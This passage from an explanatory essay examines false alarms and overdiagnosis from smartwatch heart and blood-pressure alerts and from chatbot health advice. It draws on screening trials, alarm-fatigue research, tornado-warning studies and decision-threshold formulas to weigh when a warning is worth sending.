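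Eighteen interviews can't show how common such worry is or how long it lasts. Studies of breast screening are much larger, because false-positive mammograms are common and researchers have followed the women for years. Their results seem to conflict. Anna Tosteson and colleagues (2014) interviewed 1,028 American women shortly after a mammogram and again a year later. Those with a false positive were more anxious at first, but the difference was no longer measurable after a year. John Brodersen and Volkert Siersma (2013) found that three years after doctors had declared them free of cancer, Danish women with false positives were still worse off than women with normal results.

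The results probably differ because the researchers asked different questions. Tosteson and colleagues used a short general questionnaire about anxiety. Brodersen and Siersma asked about things that matter specifically to women who have had a breast cancer scare, such as sleep, inner calm and worry about the disease. A woman can be no more anxious than anyone else in general and still dread her next mammogram. This suggests that a standard anxiety score taken months after a false alarm from a watch could miss a lasting fear about the heart.

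False positives also seem to put some women off screening. Diana Miglioretti and colleagues (2024) analyzed 3.5 million mammograms from more than a million US women. After a normal result, 77% came back for their next routine screening, compared with 67% after a false positive that led to a biopsy and 61% after one that led to a repeat mammogram in six months. Six months of uncertainty apparently discouraged women more than a biopsy did, although some who had the extra mammogram may have felt it counted as their screening for the year.

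The one direct study of false alarms from watches, by Khanh-Van Tran and colleagues (2023), followed stroke survivors who wore a smartwatch that checked for atrial fibrillation. Those who received false alerts reported lower physical well-being and less confidence in managing their symptoms. The alerts may have caused this, but it is also possible that people in declining health received more false alerts, because an unhealthy heart produces more extra beats, which can trigger them. TCTMD's *Smartwatch Increases AF Diagnosis in Older, High-risk Patients* quotes the Utah cardiologist Jared Bunch, who thinks better technology will solve inaccurate readings and the anxiety they cause. He may be right about false alarms, but better technology would not help people whose alert is correct but whose condition would never have harmed them.

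### What the watch found in EQUAL

The case for warnings depends on people like those in EQUAL, a Dutch trial of 437 patients aged 65 or over with other risk factors for stroke. *Enhanced Detection and Prompt Diagnosis of Atrial Fibrillation Using Apple Watch* (2026) reports that researchers gave 219 of them an Apple Watch for six months and left 218 to standard care. Doctors found new atrial fibrillation in 21 people with a watch (9.6%) and in 5 without (2.3%). For about every 14 people who wore the watch, one got a diagnosis that standard care would have missed in that time.

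According to the American College of Cardiology's *EQUAL*, 12 of the 21 had no symptoms, whereas all five patients diagnosed under standard care did. People like those 12 would not seek care if they followed the palpitation rule that many of the Japanese participants used. Everyone diagnosed started an anticoagulant.

The trial's false-alarm count is also fairly encouraging. TCTMD reports that 37 people had at least one watch ECG that was initially labelled atrial fibrillation. The label was right for 20 of them (54%) and wrong for 17, so about 8% of those who wore a watch had a false label within six months. Even so, emergency visits did not rise. In the watch group, 5.9% of people made one, compared with 8.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

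One reason may be that EQUAL's participants didn't have to rely on the watch's label alone for long. Two trained nurses reviewed every recording within 24 hours, took suspicious ones to a cardiologist, and phoned the patient if the arrhythmia was real. The typical participant sent in 21 recordings, so the nurses had several thousand to read. Someone who buys the same watch in a shop gets the label without a nurse's review, and EQUAL can't show how that person would fare.

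### Does finding more atrial fibrillation prevent strokes?

EQUAL was too small to say. Each group had two serious cardiovascular events, with one stroke in the watch group and none in the other. Larger trials have tested screening with medical devices, in older people who on average had much more to gain than the typical watch owner:

| Trial | Participants | Method | Atrial fibrillation diagnosed, screened v. not | Stroke, screened v. not |
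|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUARD-AF | 11,905, aged 70 or over | 14-day patch | 52% more with screening | 0.7% v. 0.6% (median 15 months) |
| AMALFI | 5,040, average age 78 | 14-day patch by mail | 6.8% v. 5.4% | 2.7% v. 2.5% (2.5 years) |
| LOOP | 6,004, aged 70 to 90 | Recorder under the skin | 31.8% v. 12.2% | 4.5% v. 5.6% (about 5 years) |

(LOOP's last column also includes clots that lodged in other arteries.)

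All three found more atrial fibrillation, but none showed a clear reduction in strokes. GUARD-AF is the weakest evidence because it ended early, with only 71 strokes across both groups. The American College of Cardiology's *GUARD-AF* quotes the researchers' caution that the findings "should not be considered conclusive".

AMALFI ran longer, and its result is easier to explain. The American College of Cardiology's *AMALFI* reports that, over the two and a half years, participants spent an average of 1.63 months on anticoagulants in the screened group and 1.14 months in the other. Screening therefore added about two weeks of treatment per person, which could hardly have prevented many strokes. The gap was small partly because doctors also found a good deal of atrial fibrillation in the unscreened group during ordinary care.

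The best result for screening comes from STROKESTOP, a Swedish trial that invited 75- and 76-year-olds to record their own ECG twice a day for two weeks. Over about seven years, 31.9% of those invited died or had a stroke, another serious clot or a serious bleed, compared with 33.0% of those not invited. The benefit was small and barely statistically significant. But only about half of those invited took part, so the effect on people who did the recordings may have been larger.

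None of these trials used a consumer watch. The Heartline trial does, and it is large enough to be informative. *The Heartline experience* describes 34,244 Americans aged 65 or over. Researchers randomly assigned three-quarters of them to receive a watch and the rest to receive none. TCTMD reported that the results were due at a cardiology meeting at the end of March 2026. But in October, Stump and colleagues still described Heartline as "yet-to-be published", and wrote that no published trial had assessed whether smartwatches that detect atrial fibrillation reduce strokes or other clots.

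### When the warning is right and still does no good

Overdiagnosis is the correct detection of a condition that would never have harmed the person. Further tests can expose a false alarm, but they will confirm an overdiagnosis because the condition is there. Even a perfectly accurate detector might overdiagnose many people.

In LOOP, 318 of every 1,000 people with a recorder under the skin received a diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, compared with 122 of every 1,000 without one, a difference of 196. The recorder group had about 11 fewer strokes and other clots per 1,000 and about 8 more major bleeds, but either difference could be due to chance. If the reduction in strokes and clots is real, there were roughly 18 extra diagnoses for each one prevented. Most of those 18 people would have had no stroke during the five years of the study even if nobody had found their arrhythmia.

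Many of the episodes that long monitoring finds are brief. In GUARD-AF, the typical screened person with atrial fibrillation had it for 0.48% of the two weeks, or about an hour and a half. In more than half of the cases that the patch found in AMALFI, it took up less than a tenth of the recording. Doctors' knowledge of how dangerous atrial fibrillation is comes mostly from patients with much more of it. Nobody yet knows exactly how much justifies treatment, and a quarter of the GUARD-AF cases involved several hours, which worried the researchers. The *2026 Asia Pacific Heart Rhythm Society (APHRS) Guidelines (Part I)* (2026) warn that more sensitive monitoring may find more of these brief cases as well as more false positives. Because the watch tends to miss short episodes, it may spare some wearers a diagnosis they don't need.

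How much a correct warning helps also depends on the patient's age. The people found to have atrial fibrillation in the Apple Heart Study were 59 on average, and Johnson and colleagues point out that many of them would have too low a risk of stroke to benefit from an anticoagulant. Very old people have a high risk of stroke but also bleed more easily. The American College of Cardiology's *Digital Technologies For Atrial Fibrillation in Older Adults* (2025) suggests that people aged 65 to 74 may benefit most. If so, a maker that sends the same alert at every age sends many of its correct warnings to people doctors can do little to help.

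People who are overdiagnosed can almost never tell. The classic example is South Korea, where doctors began offering cheap ultrasound scans of the thyroid alongside other cancer screening. By 2011, the rate of thyroid cancer diagnoses was 15 times what it had been in 1993, but Hyeong Sik Ahn, Hyun Jung Kim and Gilbert Welch reported in 2014 that the death rate from thyroid cancer had not changed. Nearly all the patients had surgery, which left about one in ten with a lasting disorder of calcium control and one in fifty with a paralyzed vocal cord. Any of these patients could reasonably have believed that the scan had saved their life. For the same reason, grateful letters from watch owners are poor evidence that a warning helps, even when every diagnosis in them is correct.

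### Incidental findings from a whole medical record

A watch checks for a short list of conditions, but an assistant with access to someone's whole medical record can comment on anything in it, including slightly abnormal blood tests from ten years ago and a radiologist's passing remark about a small cyst. If a user asks about knee pain and the assistant mentions the cyst, it has produced an incidental finding without anyone ordering a new test.

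An assistant could sometimes catch a cancer early by pointing out a missed follow-up. For example, a radiologist may recommend a second scan of a lung nodule in six months, but the patient changes doctors and never has the scan. But the assistant often can't tell a forgotten finding from one that a doctor considered and dismissed, because doctors don't always write down why they did nothing. If it mentions every finding without a recorded follow-up, the user may take a dozen of them to a doctor who settled most of them years ago.

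Clinical geneticists faced a similar problem when it became cheap to read all of a patient's genes. A laboratory that sequences a child's DNA to explain seizures can also see whether the child carries a variant that causes cancer in middle age. In 2013 the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics (ACMG) published a list of 56 genes that laboratories should check when they sequenced a patient's DNA for any reason. By 2025 the list had grown to 84 genes, including those for inherited breast and colon cancers, very high cholesterol and dangerous heart rhythms.

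Only a few per cent of patients get an unexpected finding, because two rules limit what laboratories report. A gene goes on the list only if the disease is serious and doctors can do something useful about it, such as start screening early or prescribe a drug. Laboratories report a variant in a listed gene only if there is good evidence that it causes disease. Everyone carries rare variants whose effects nobody understands, and laboratories leave those out of these additional results.

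The ACMG first wanted laboratories to report these findings whether or not the patient wished to know, arguing that a doctor who sees a preventable danger has a duty to mention it. Many geneticists and ethicists objected that people have a right not to know, and in 2014 the college changed its position to let patients decline before the test. Patients therefore choose before they know whether anything has been found, usually after talking with a professional.

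Makers of record-reading assistants could adopt most of this. They could agree with clinicians on a list of findings that the assistant should raise without being asked. Each finding would have to be serious and have a next step that is known to help, and the record would have to show no sign that anyone has taken that step. The assistant would raise the overdue lung scan but not the old cyst. Users could choose at set-up whether to be told about such findings, and the assistant would still answer direct questions about anything in the record.

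The comparison has limits. A disease-causing variant stays in a person's DNA for life, but last year's potassium level may be irrelevant today, so a list for medical records would need time limits too. People also click through set-up screens without reading them, so those screens are a poor substitute for talking to a genetic counselor. The ACMG says that its list is not meant for screening the general public. One reason is that researchers learned how dangerous many of these variants are by studying families with many sick members, and the same variant tends to cause disease less often in people without such a family history. An assistant used by millions of mostly healthy people would have the same problem with almost any finding on its list.

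### Who pays for the follow-up

The watch's maker pays for almost nothing that follows an alert. The Apple Heart Study provided participants with the video consultation and the patch. An ordinary owner has to arrange both, and the owner, an insurer or a public health service pays for them. Chernoff had good insurance, but an uninsured American could owe thousands of dollars for the same night in the hospital, and may stay home to avoid the bill even when the alert is right.

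Johnson and colleagues estimate that there are 560 million watches with pulse sensors in the world. If 0.8% of the owners got a notification, as in the Apple and Fitbit studies, and each then wore a patch for a week, about 4.5 million people would produce 31 million days of recordings to analyze. If the patch found atrial fibrillation in one in three of them, as in the Apple study, about 3 million would have worn it without finding it.

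Follow-up testing after these warnings also makes other patients wait, because clinics have a limited number of monitors and of people trained to read the recordings. Atrial fibrillation is found in 15% to 24% of patients who have just had a stroke, and treating it could prevent another stroke. But many of these patients get less than the recommended three days of monitoring because of cost and limited access. Johnson and colleagues conclude that the millions of days of monitoring would probably be better spent on patients like these. They suggest having the watch prompt its owner to record an ECG immediately and sending the recording to a clinic only if an AI system finds an arrhythmia. The maker's own product would then do the first round of checking.

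## Do people stop heeding warnings when most are false?

False alarms can do harm later if someone who has had several of them ignores a true warning. Hospital staff dismiss most of the alerts they see, often for good reason. The best evidence about the public comes from studies of tornado warnings, and those studies disagree. Most people who wear a health watch get few or no warnings, so they are unlikely to tire of them. Users are more likely to start ignoring a chatbot's advice to see a doctor if it appears in every answer.

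### Alarm fatigue in hospitals

Alarm fatigue is a weakened response to alarms after many false or unimportant ones. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) describes a death that made the problem widely known in 2010. A patient's monitor at a prestigious American hospital sounded several alarms for a low heart rate before the patient's heart stopped, but nobody working on the unit that day recalled hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

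Researchers recorded every alarm in five intensive care units in San Francisco for 31 days. The monitors of 461 patients produced more than 2.5 million alarms. Most were silent messages on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, which is 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes. Nurse scientists checked 12,671 alarms that signaled one of six serious heart rhythm problems and judged 88.8% of them false. Even among the 168 correct alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast and potentially deadly rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to need treatment.

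Designers often accept this many false alarms on purpose. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (2019) calls this the fail-safe approach, in which designers set the threshold very low so that the alarm misses as few emergencies as possible. The approach works only if people keep responding. Drew and colleagues counted alarms but did not time the nurses' responses, so their study can't show how often the approach failed.

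### Why dismissing an alert is often right

Responses to prescribing alerts are easier to study because the software records them. If a doctor orders a drug that may interact with another, an alert appears and the doctor accepts or overrides it. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, in which clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reported an average override rate of about 80% for drug interaction alerts.

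Many of the overrides were correct. For example, a patient may have taken the same two drugs together for years without trouble. In the studies Poly and colleagues reviewed, the share of overrides that experts judged appropriate ranged from 29% to 100%. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* (2022), reviewers checked 382 alerts against patients' records and found only 28 (7.3%) clinically relevant. The researchers had chosen drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, so the usual share is probably higher. A doctor who dismissed all 382 alerts unread would have been right 93% of the time but would have missed the 28 relevant ones. Five of the studies in Poly and colleagues' review looked for harm from inappropriate overrides, and all five found more adverse drug effects.

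A high override rate is weak evidence of alert fatigue. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that gave a measurable definition of alert fatigue. The paper recommends looking for a lasting fall in the rate of appropriate responses from a baseline. By this measure, a doctor who skips useless alerts but still acts on the important ones is not fatigued.

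### Distrust, overload and repetition

People might stop responding to alerts because they have learned that most are wrong, because they get more than they have time to read, or because they have seen the same words so often that they no longer notice them. The reason matters because more accurate alerts won't help someone who has stopped reading them.

In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested some of these explanations using the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City. Over three and a half years, the clinicians received about 1.3 million reminders for things such as flu vaccines and diabetes tests. The typical clinician accepted about a fifth of them.

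For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given reminder. They were also 10% less likely to accept reminders for every five-percentage-point rise in the share that repeated an earlier one for the same patient that year. But clinicians who saw more patients were no less likely to accept reminders, so a heavy workload alone doesn't seem to explain the drop.

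Ancker and colleagues followed six new reminders and found that acceptance did not start high and then decline, as it should if people tire of a message just by seeing it for months. But six reminders is a small sample, and they cite an earlier study in which doctors' response to a prompt about recruiting patients for a clinical trial did decline, from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

Distrust could also explain the effect of repeats. But if a doctor has already decided that a patient doesn't need a test, a second reminder contains nothing new, and skipping it is sensible. There were more than a million reminders, too many for the researchers to check which ones were useful. They also compared clinicians who differed in other ways, so some of the gap may have causes that the records don't show.

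Research on computer security provides clearer evidence that people stop noticing repeated messages. Anthony Vance and colleagues (2018) showed people security warnings over a five-day workweek while recording their brain activity and eye movements. Attention to the warnings declined with repetition and recovered only partly between days. In a second experiment, people installing phone apps became much less likely over three weeks to heed warnings about what data each app would collect.

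### Acting on a warning, and relaxing without one

Researchers who study how people work with machines distinguish compliance (acting when a warning comes) from reliance (relaxing when there is no warning). One would expect false alarms to reduce compliance and missed cases to reduce reliance.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students. Each used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a hard-to-read gauge for failures. The gauge failed in 40 of the 80 trials. Some students had no alarm and others had a perfect one. A third group's alarm caught every failure but also sounded in 32 of the 40 trials without a failure. The remaining students had an alarm that never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures.

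Missed failures reduced only students' reliance on the alarm's silence, as expected, but false alarms also reduced their compliance when it sounded. Students whose alarm often sounded falsely followed the target less accurately even while the alarm was silent, apparently because they kept checking the gauge themselves. They were also worse at detecting failures than students with no alarm, even though their alarm was right 56% of the time.

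Not every experiment finds that people heed warnings less when more of them are false. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (2026), people looking for road hazards ignored the warning sounds whether or not the sounds were reliable. The study also cites driving simulator experiments in which people complied with warnings about equally often at different false-alarm rates.

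The students in Dixon and colleagues' experiment knew what kind of mistakes to expect from their alarm, and they saw after each trial whether they had answered correctly. Watch wearers get much less feedback, and almost none about missed cases, so they may learn to distrust the warnings but have no reason to stop taking the lack of a warning as reassurance. With a feature like Apple's, which missed 59% of the people with hypertension in its trial, that false reassurance could be more dangerous than distrust of the warnings.

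An explicit all-clear can make this worse. *The message matters* (2024) describes experiments in which people searching for cancers with a computer's advice missed more of them when it displayed "No Recall" than when it displayed "Recall". A watch that sends no alert gives no such message, but a chatbot often tells people that a symptom is probably nothing serious.

### What tornado warnings show

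Tornado warnings, like health warnings, go to ordinary people, concern a rare danger and are mostly false. No tornado follows about three-quarters of the warnings issued by the US National Weather Service. Forecasters call this share the false-alarm ratio, which is one minus the positive predictive value.

The strongest evidence that people stop heeding warnings comes from tornado casualties. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter's *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009) found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings were false, after allowing for other differences. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share raised expected deaths by 12% to 29%. (An increase of that size is roughly the gap between an average area and one with a larger share of false alarms than five areas in six.) The harm from false alarms was about as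 large as the benefit of longer notice, so forecasters may not be able to save lives just by warning more readily.

Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, asked people what they had done during a tornado warning in the past month. People in counties with higher false-alarm rates were less likely to have taken shelter. In the study's statistical model, a rate ten percentage points higher was associated with roughly 40% lower odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing. But people had little idea how common false alarms were. Almost two-thirds rated their frequency at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although in most areas more than half of the warnings were false. Their ratings also didn't predict what they did. The researchers urge "significant caution" about the result, and it is hard to see how a false-alarm rate that people don't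 notice could change their behavior. People may become a little slower to act after each false alarm without keeping count, or the counties may differ in some way the study didn't measure.

Lim, Liu and Egnoto, in *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), surveyed about 4,000 people in the southeastern United States and found that the actual share of warnings that were false had no effect on whether people said they had acted on one. People who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to say they had acted. 58% agreed that after a false alarm they would be more likely to listen to the next warning, and 38% agreed that they would second-guess it. After a false alarm, people mainly reported feeling relief and gratitude, and they were no angrier than during the warning.

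These studies conflict less than they seem to. In the counties that Lim and colleagues studied, the average false-alarm ratio was 87% to 88%, and about 30% of the respondents lived where every warning in five years had been false. The ratio varied so little between counties that the surveys could easily have missed a real effect. The surveys also relied partly on what people thought they would do, which may differ from what they would actually do. In a laboratory experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn (2015), people used computer advice to decide whether to salt icy roads. Slightly lowering the false-alarm rate made no significant difference to whether they followed the advice, but they made worse decisions when the rate was very high or very low. The casualty figures are the hardest evidence to dismiss, so frequent false alarms probably reduce the response to tornado warnings, though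 much less than the fable of the boy who cried wolf suggests.

False alarms may also make people respond more slowly instead of ignoring a warning altogether. Carnation, Washington, has a siren to warn residents if a nearby dam fails, and it has sounded falsely several times. One resident told Nautilus that if it went off again, she would probably panic but would check that the danger was real before doing anything. That delay could be fatal if the dam had failed. After an alert about possible hypertension, however, the person should check the warning, and spending a few days doing so with a blood pressure cuff will do no harm. A little distrust is therefore less dangerous for conditions that develop slowly than for emergencies such as a stroke, where a delay of minutes matters.

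### A watch that rarely warns

In the Apple Heart Study, only about one wearer in 200 got an irregular-pulse notification over roughly four months. Heart warnings that rare are unlikely to wear people out on their own. But a watch also sends notifications about messages, exercise goals and standing up, so a health warning may be one of dozens that day, and the wearer could swipe it away out of habit.

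Distrust is a greater danger for the few people who get repeated false alarms. In the two-year study of Apple's hypertension feature, most false alarms went to the same people. A woman whose watch warns her every few months, but whose cuff shows normal blood pressure each time, has good reason to stop believing the watch. If her blood pressure rises five years later, she may well ignore the same alert.

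In the Omron study of home heart monitors in Japan, people were more likely to see a doctor after alerts on two consecutive days, which is somewhat reassuring. But most participants never learned whether an alert had been false, so they had little chance to learn to distrust the alerts.

Neither study tested whether people who had received several false alarms later ignored a true one. According to El-Medany and colleagues, many studies of AI that reads wearable electrocardiograms measure accuracy but don't examine the effects of false alerts. Hospitals have more experience with alerts from wearable devices, but those alerts go to staff. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026) reviewed 48 studies of such alerts and found mainly negative effects in 30 of them. In some hospitals, staff turned the alarms off.

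Watch owners can do the same. Chernoff's cardiologist suggested that he do so after a correct alert. An unnecessary night in the hospital can damage trust as much as a false alarm.

### A chatbot that always says "see a doctor"

Someone who asks a chatbot two health questions a week and is told to consult a doctor each time will see that advice about 100 times a year. Sick and healthy people are equally likely to see it, so it has a likelihood ratio of 1 and doesn't change the odds that a user is ill. Users who learn to skip it lose nothing at first, but they may also skip it when the chatbot has a specific reason to think they need a doctor.

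Ancker and colleagues' study of repeated reminders and Vance and colleagues' study of app warnings both suggest that users will learn to skip a chatbot's repeated health warnings. Neither is a perfect comparison, because a person worried about chest pain probably reads more carefully than someone installing a game, and a chatbot can phrase the same advice in many ways. To settle the question, researchers would have to follow the same users for weeks and see whether they acted on the advice when the problem was serious.

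Chatbots already give fewer standard disclaimers than they used to. Sonali Sharma, Ahmed Alaa and Roxana Daneshjou (2025) found that 26.3% of language models' answers to medical questions in 2022 included a statement that the model was not qualified to give medical advice. By 2025, only about 1% did. If users were skipping the disclaimers anyway, little was lost, but new users may now be less aware that a chatbot can be wrong.

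Advice to seek care is still common. Hua and colleagues found that chatbots often give it before asking the questions that would show whether the person needs care, and their paper cites research on alert fatigue as one reason for concern. The reply to the dizzy user in the first section listed a dozen emergency signs. Someone who gets a list like that for every minor complaint may stop reading before reaching the one sign that applies to them.

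### Remedies that researchers have tested

The simplest remedy is to send fewer useless alerts. Deborah Whalen and colleagues (2014) changed the alarm settings on a heart ward at Boston Medical Center and cut the number of audible alarms by 89%. Staff and patients were more satisfied afterwards. Drew and colleagues suggest that monitors should sound for atrial fibrillation only when it starts and stops, because a patient who has it all the time can otherwise set off the alarm repeatedly. A watch could likewise stop notifying people about atrial fibrillation once a doctor has diagnosed it. Such cuts may need to be large, since small ones made no significant difference in LeClerc and Joslyn's experiment.

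Another remedy is to make serious warnings look different from minor ones. Marilyn Paterno and colleagues (2009) compared two hospitals that used the same list of drug interactions. One sorted its alerts into levels by severity and the other showed them all the same way. Doctors accepted 29% of alerts at the first hospital and 10% at the second. For the most severe interactions, the figures were 100% and 34%. The first hospital reached 100% because its system did not let doctors go ahead with those orders. A consumer product can't force anyone to see a doctor, and the 34% suggests that many people may dismiss even the most serious warning if it looks like all the others.

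For a chatbot, separate levels would mean keeping emergency wording for likely emergencies and leaving it out of answers about a mild cold, with a threshold for each level. Varying a warning's appearance can also help. In Vance and colleagues' three-week experiment, people whose warnings kept changing continued to heed them much more than people who always saw the same design. But a new design would only help people notice the warning, and they would soon learn to skip it again if it was never relevant.

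A maker could also explain false alarms. Trainor and colleagues point out that the National Weather Service has no system for telling people that a tornado warning was false, or why. Mary Dzindolet and colleagues (2003) had students search photographs for a camouflaged soldier with a computer's help. After seeing the computer make mistakes, the students distrusted it even when it was reliable, unless the researchers had told them why it might err. But the explanation also increased trust in an unreliable computer.

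After a normal follow-up, a watch maker could tell the wearer that harmless extra heartbeats can look like atrial fibrillation, and that a later alert could still be real. But the company would need the follow-up result, which usually stays with the doctor. It could instead put the explanation in the original alert, which is closer to what Dzindolet and colleagues tested. The wearer would then know before seeing a doctor that the alert might be false, and would have less reason to feel misled if it was.

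## How likely should a problem be before the system warns?

Raising the warning threshold reduces false alarms but adds missed cases. The right threshold depends on how much good a correct warning does and how much harm a false one does. In 1975 the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer turned that comparison into a formula. They wrote it for doctors deciding whether to treat a patient who might have a disease, but it applies equally well to warnings.

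### The threshold formula

The formula needs two quantities. B is the net benefit of warning someone who has the condition, meaning how much better off that person is with the warning than without it. H is the net harm of warning someone who does not have it, which includes worry, expense and any injury from follow-up tests. If a person's chance of having the condition is p, a warning brings an expected benefit of p × B and an expected harm of (1 − p) × H. It is worth sending when

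p × B > (1 − p) × H

Rearranging gives the threshold:

p > H ÷ (H + B)

If B is 50 times H, the threshold is 1 ÷ 51, or about 2%. Suppose the system warns 1,000 people who each have a 2% chance of being ill. The 20 who are ill gain 50 units each, or 1,000 in total, and the 980 who are healthy lose one unit each, or 980 in total, so the warnings are just worth sending. If the chance were 1%, the gain would be 500 and the loss 990.

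At a 2% threshold, 49 out of 50 people just above the threshold get a false alarm, but it is still right to warn them. A low positive predictive value therefore doesn't by itself show that a maker has set its threshold too low. The formula also applies to a person at the threshold, not to the average person warned, who is more likely to be ill.

*The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) breaks B down for treatments. Suppose a disease seriously harms 20% of untreated patients, and treatment prevents half of that harm but seriously harms 1% of everyone who gets it. Treatment prevents harm in 10% of the people who have the disease, so the threshold is 1% ÷ 10%, or 10%. A patient who minds the treatment's harm twice as much as the disease's harm should have a threshold of 20%. A more effective treatment would lower the threshold.

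A warning helps only if the person acts on it. In the Omron study in Japan, fewer than a quarter of the people alerted went to a doctor because of the alert. If three-quarters of people ignore a warning, its benefit falls to about a quarter of what it would be if everyone acted. The harm from unnecessary tests falls too, but people who ignore the warning may still worry, so the threshold should rise. Overdiagnosis also reduces B, because B is an average over everyone who has the condition, including people it would never have harmed.

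### How the advice changes the threshold

A warning that tells people to measure their blood pressure at home costs a healthy person a few minutes a day and perhaps the price of a cuff. One that sends them to the emergency department can cost a night's sleep and thousands of dollars. The invented numbers below show how much this matters:

| Possible problem | Advice | Harm if healthy (H) | Benefit if ill (B) | Warn above |
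|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypertension | Measure at home for a week | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| Hypertension | See a doctor this week | 5 | 50 | 9% |
| Hypertension | Go to the emergency department | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| Heart attack | Go to the emergency department | 50 | 5,000 | 1% |

Emergency departments do little for ordinary hypertension beyond measuring blood pressure, so the system would have to be fairly sure someone has it before sending them there. Going to the emergency department for a possible heart attack can save a life, so the threshold for that warning is the lowest in the table.

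Health services sometimes set such thresholds openly. In 2015 the UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) based its advice on the principle that family doctors should urgently refer adults whose symptoms carry at least a 3% chance of cancer. At exactly 3%, doctors refer about 32 people without cancer for each person with it. NICE's earlier guidance had mostly required a chance of 5% or more.

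### Net benefit, and whether to warn everyone

The formula says when to warn one person. To judge a whole detector, researchers use a related measure called net benefit, which Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced in *Decision curve analysis* in 2006:

net benefit = (true warnings ÷ people checked) − (false alarms ÷ people checked) × p ÷ (1 − p)

Here p is the threshold probability, at which p ÷ (1 − p) equals H ÷ B. This ratio therefore converts false alarms into the same units as true warnings. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, explain how a doctor might choose p. A doctor who would do no more than ten prostate biopsies to find one dangerous cancer has a threshold of 10%. The odds are 1 to 9, which means the doctor considers missing a cancer nine times as bad as doing an unnecessary biopsy. The threshold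 could be lower for suspected skin cancer, because a skin biopsy is much safer.

People disagree about p, so researchers plot the net benefit as a curve over a range of values. They compare the detector with two simpler policies, acting on everybody and acting on nobody. If the detector does worse than either policy at a given threshold, it isn't worth using at that threshold, however accurate it is.

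Apple's trial supplies the counts for such a comparison. The watch gave 241 true warnings and 99 false ones among 1,863 people, of whom 585 had hypertension and 1,278 did not. At a threshold of 20%, each false alarm counts as a quarter of a true warning, so the watch's net benefit is (241 − 99 × 0.25) ÷ 1,863, or 0.116. That is as good as finding 11.6 people with hypertension per 100 without any false alarms. The alternative policy is to skip the detector and advise all 1,863 people to measure their blood pressure. Per 100 people, the results are:

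| Threshold | False alarms worth accepting per case found | Net benefit of the watch | Net benefit of advising everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 12.3 | 23.8 |
| 20% | 4 | 11.6 | 14.3 |
| 30% | 2.3 | 10.7 | 2.0 |
| 50% | 1 | 7.6 | −37.2 |
| 75% | 0.3 | −3.0 | −174.4 |

(Advising nobody always scores zero.)

The two policies are equally good at a threshold of about 23%, which is the chance of hypertension among people who got no alert. Below that, advising everyone is better, because even people without an alert are likely enough to have hypertension that they should measure their blood pressure. Above about 71%, the chance among people who got an alert, it is better to advise nobody.

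The 23% comes from a sample in which people at risk were overrepresented. If the base rate were 20% and the watch's accuracy were unchanged, the lower limit would be about 14%. The limit also varies with age. In Lin's figures by age, the watch is useful for thresholds between 10% and 47% for adults under 30, and between 34% and 81% for those aged 60 and over. Someone with a threshold of 25% should therefore pay attention to the alert at age 28, but at 65 should use a cuff whether or not an alert comes.

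A threshold of 23% is hard to defend when the advice is only to use a blood pressure cuff. It implies that finding one person with undiagnosed hypertension justifies having at most about 3.4 healthy people measure their blood pressure for a week. Most doctors would probably accept far more than that, and US guidelines already recommend regular checks for all adults.

Many people ignore advice that is given to everyone. Someone who has ignored posters about blood pressure for years might respond to a message about their own pulse. If people who ignore advice neither gain nor lose from it, then at a 10% threshold the watch does more good than general advice once people are about twice as likely to follow its alerts as they are to follow general advice. A watch could also do both, sending its alerts and reminding every owner once a year to use a cuff.

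### Why Apple favors specificity

Developers plot a detector's sensitivity and specificity at different thresholds to get a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, then choose an operating point on the curve. Apple chose a point that prioritized high specificity while still notifying "a significant portion" of people with hypertension.

Apple limits false alarms mainly to keep users' trust. In *How Apple built hypertension notifications for Apple Watch* (2026), Steve Waydo, who directs health sensing at the company, says that catching more cases would also mean notifying people who don't need it, which "undermines the utility of the whole thing". In The Loop's *Interview with Dr. Sumbul Desai, Apple’s VP of Health* (2019), Desai had already said that Apple "designed toward specificity" for its irregular-pulse feature. *From the Ward to the Wrist* (Handler, 2025) reports Desai's view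 that at Apple's scale false positives can flood clinics as well as erode trust.

Two further arguments support the choice. First, so many people are undiagnosed that even a detector that finds four in ten of them finds a great many, which Desai calls "better than zero". Second, Healthbeat's *What the Apple Watch teaches public health about monitoring disease* (2025) points out that the watch may detect a missed case in a later month.

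The argument that false warnings reduce trust is plausible but hard to quantify. People respond less to some kinds of warning when many are false, but the evidence on the public is mixed, and no study has measured the effect for watches. Apple also has to avoid overselling the alert if it wants to keep people's trust. Desai told Phelan, in *Apple explains how its new Watch can measure how hard your heart is beating*, that Apple feels "very confidently" that an alert will lead to a diagnosis, although about three in ten alerts in the trial were false.

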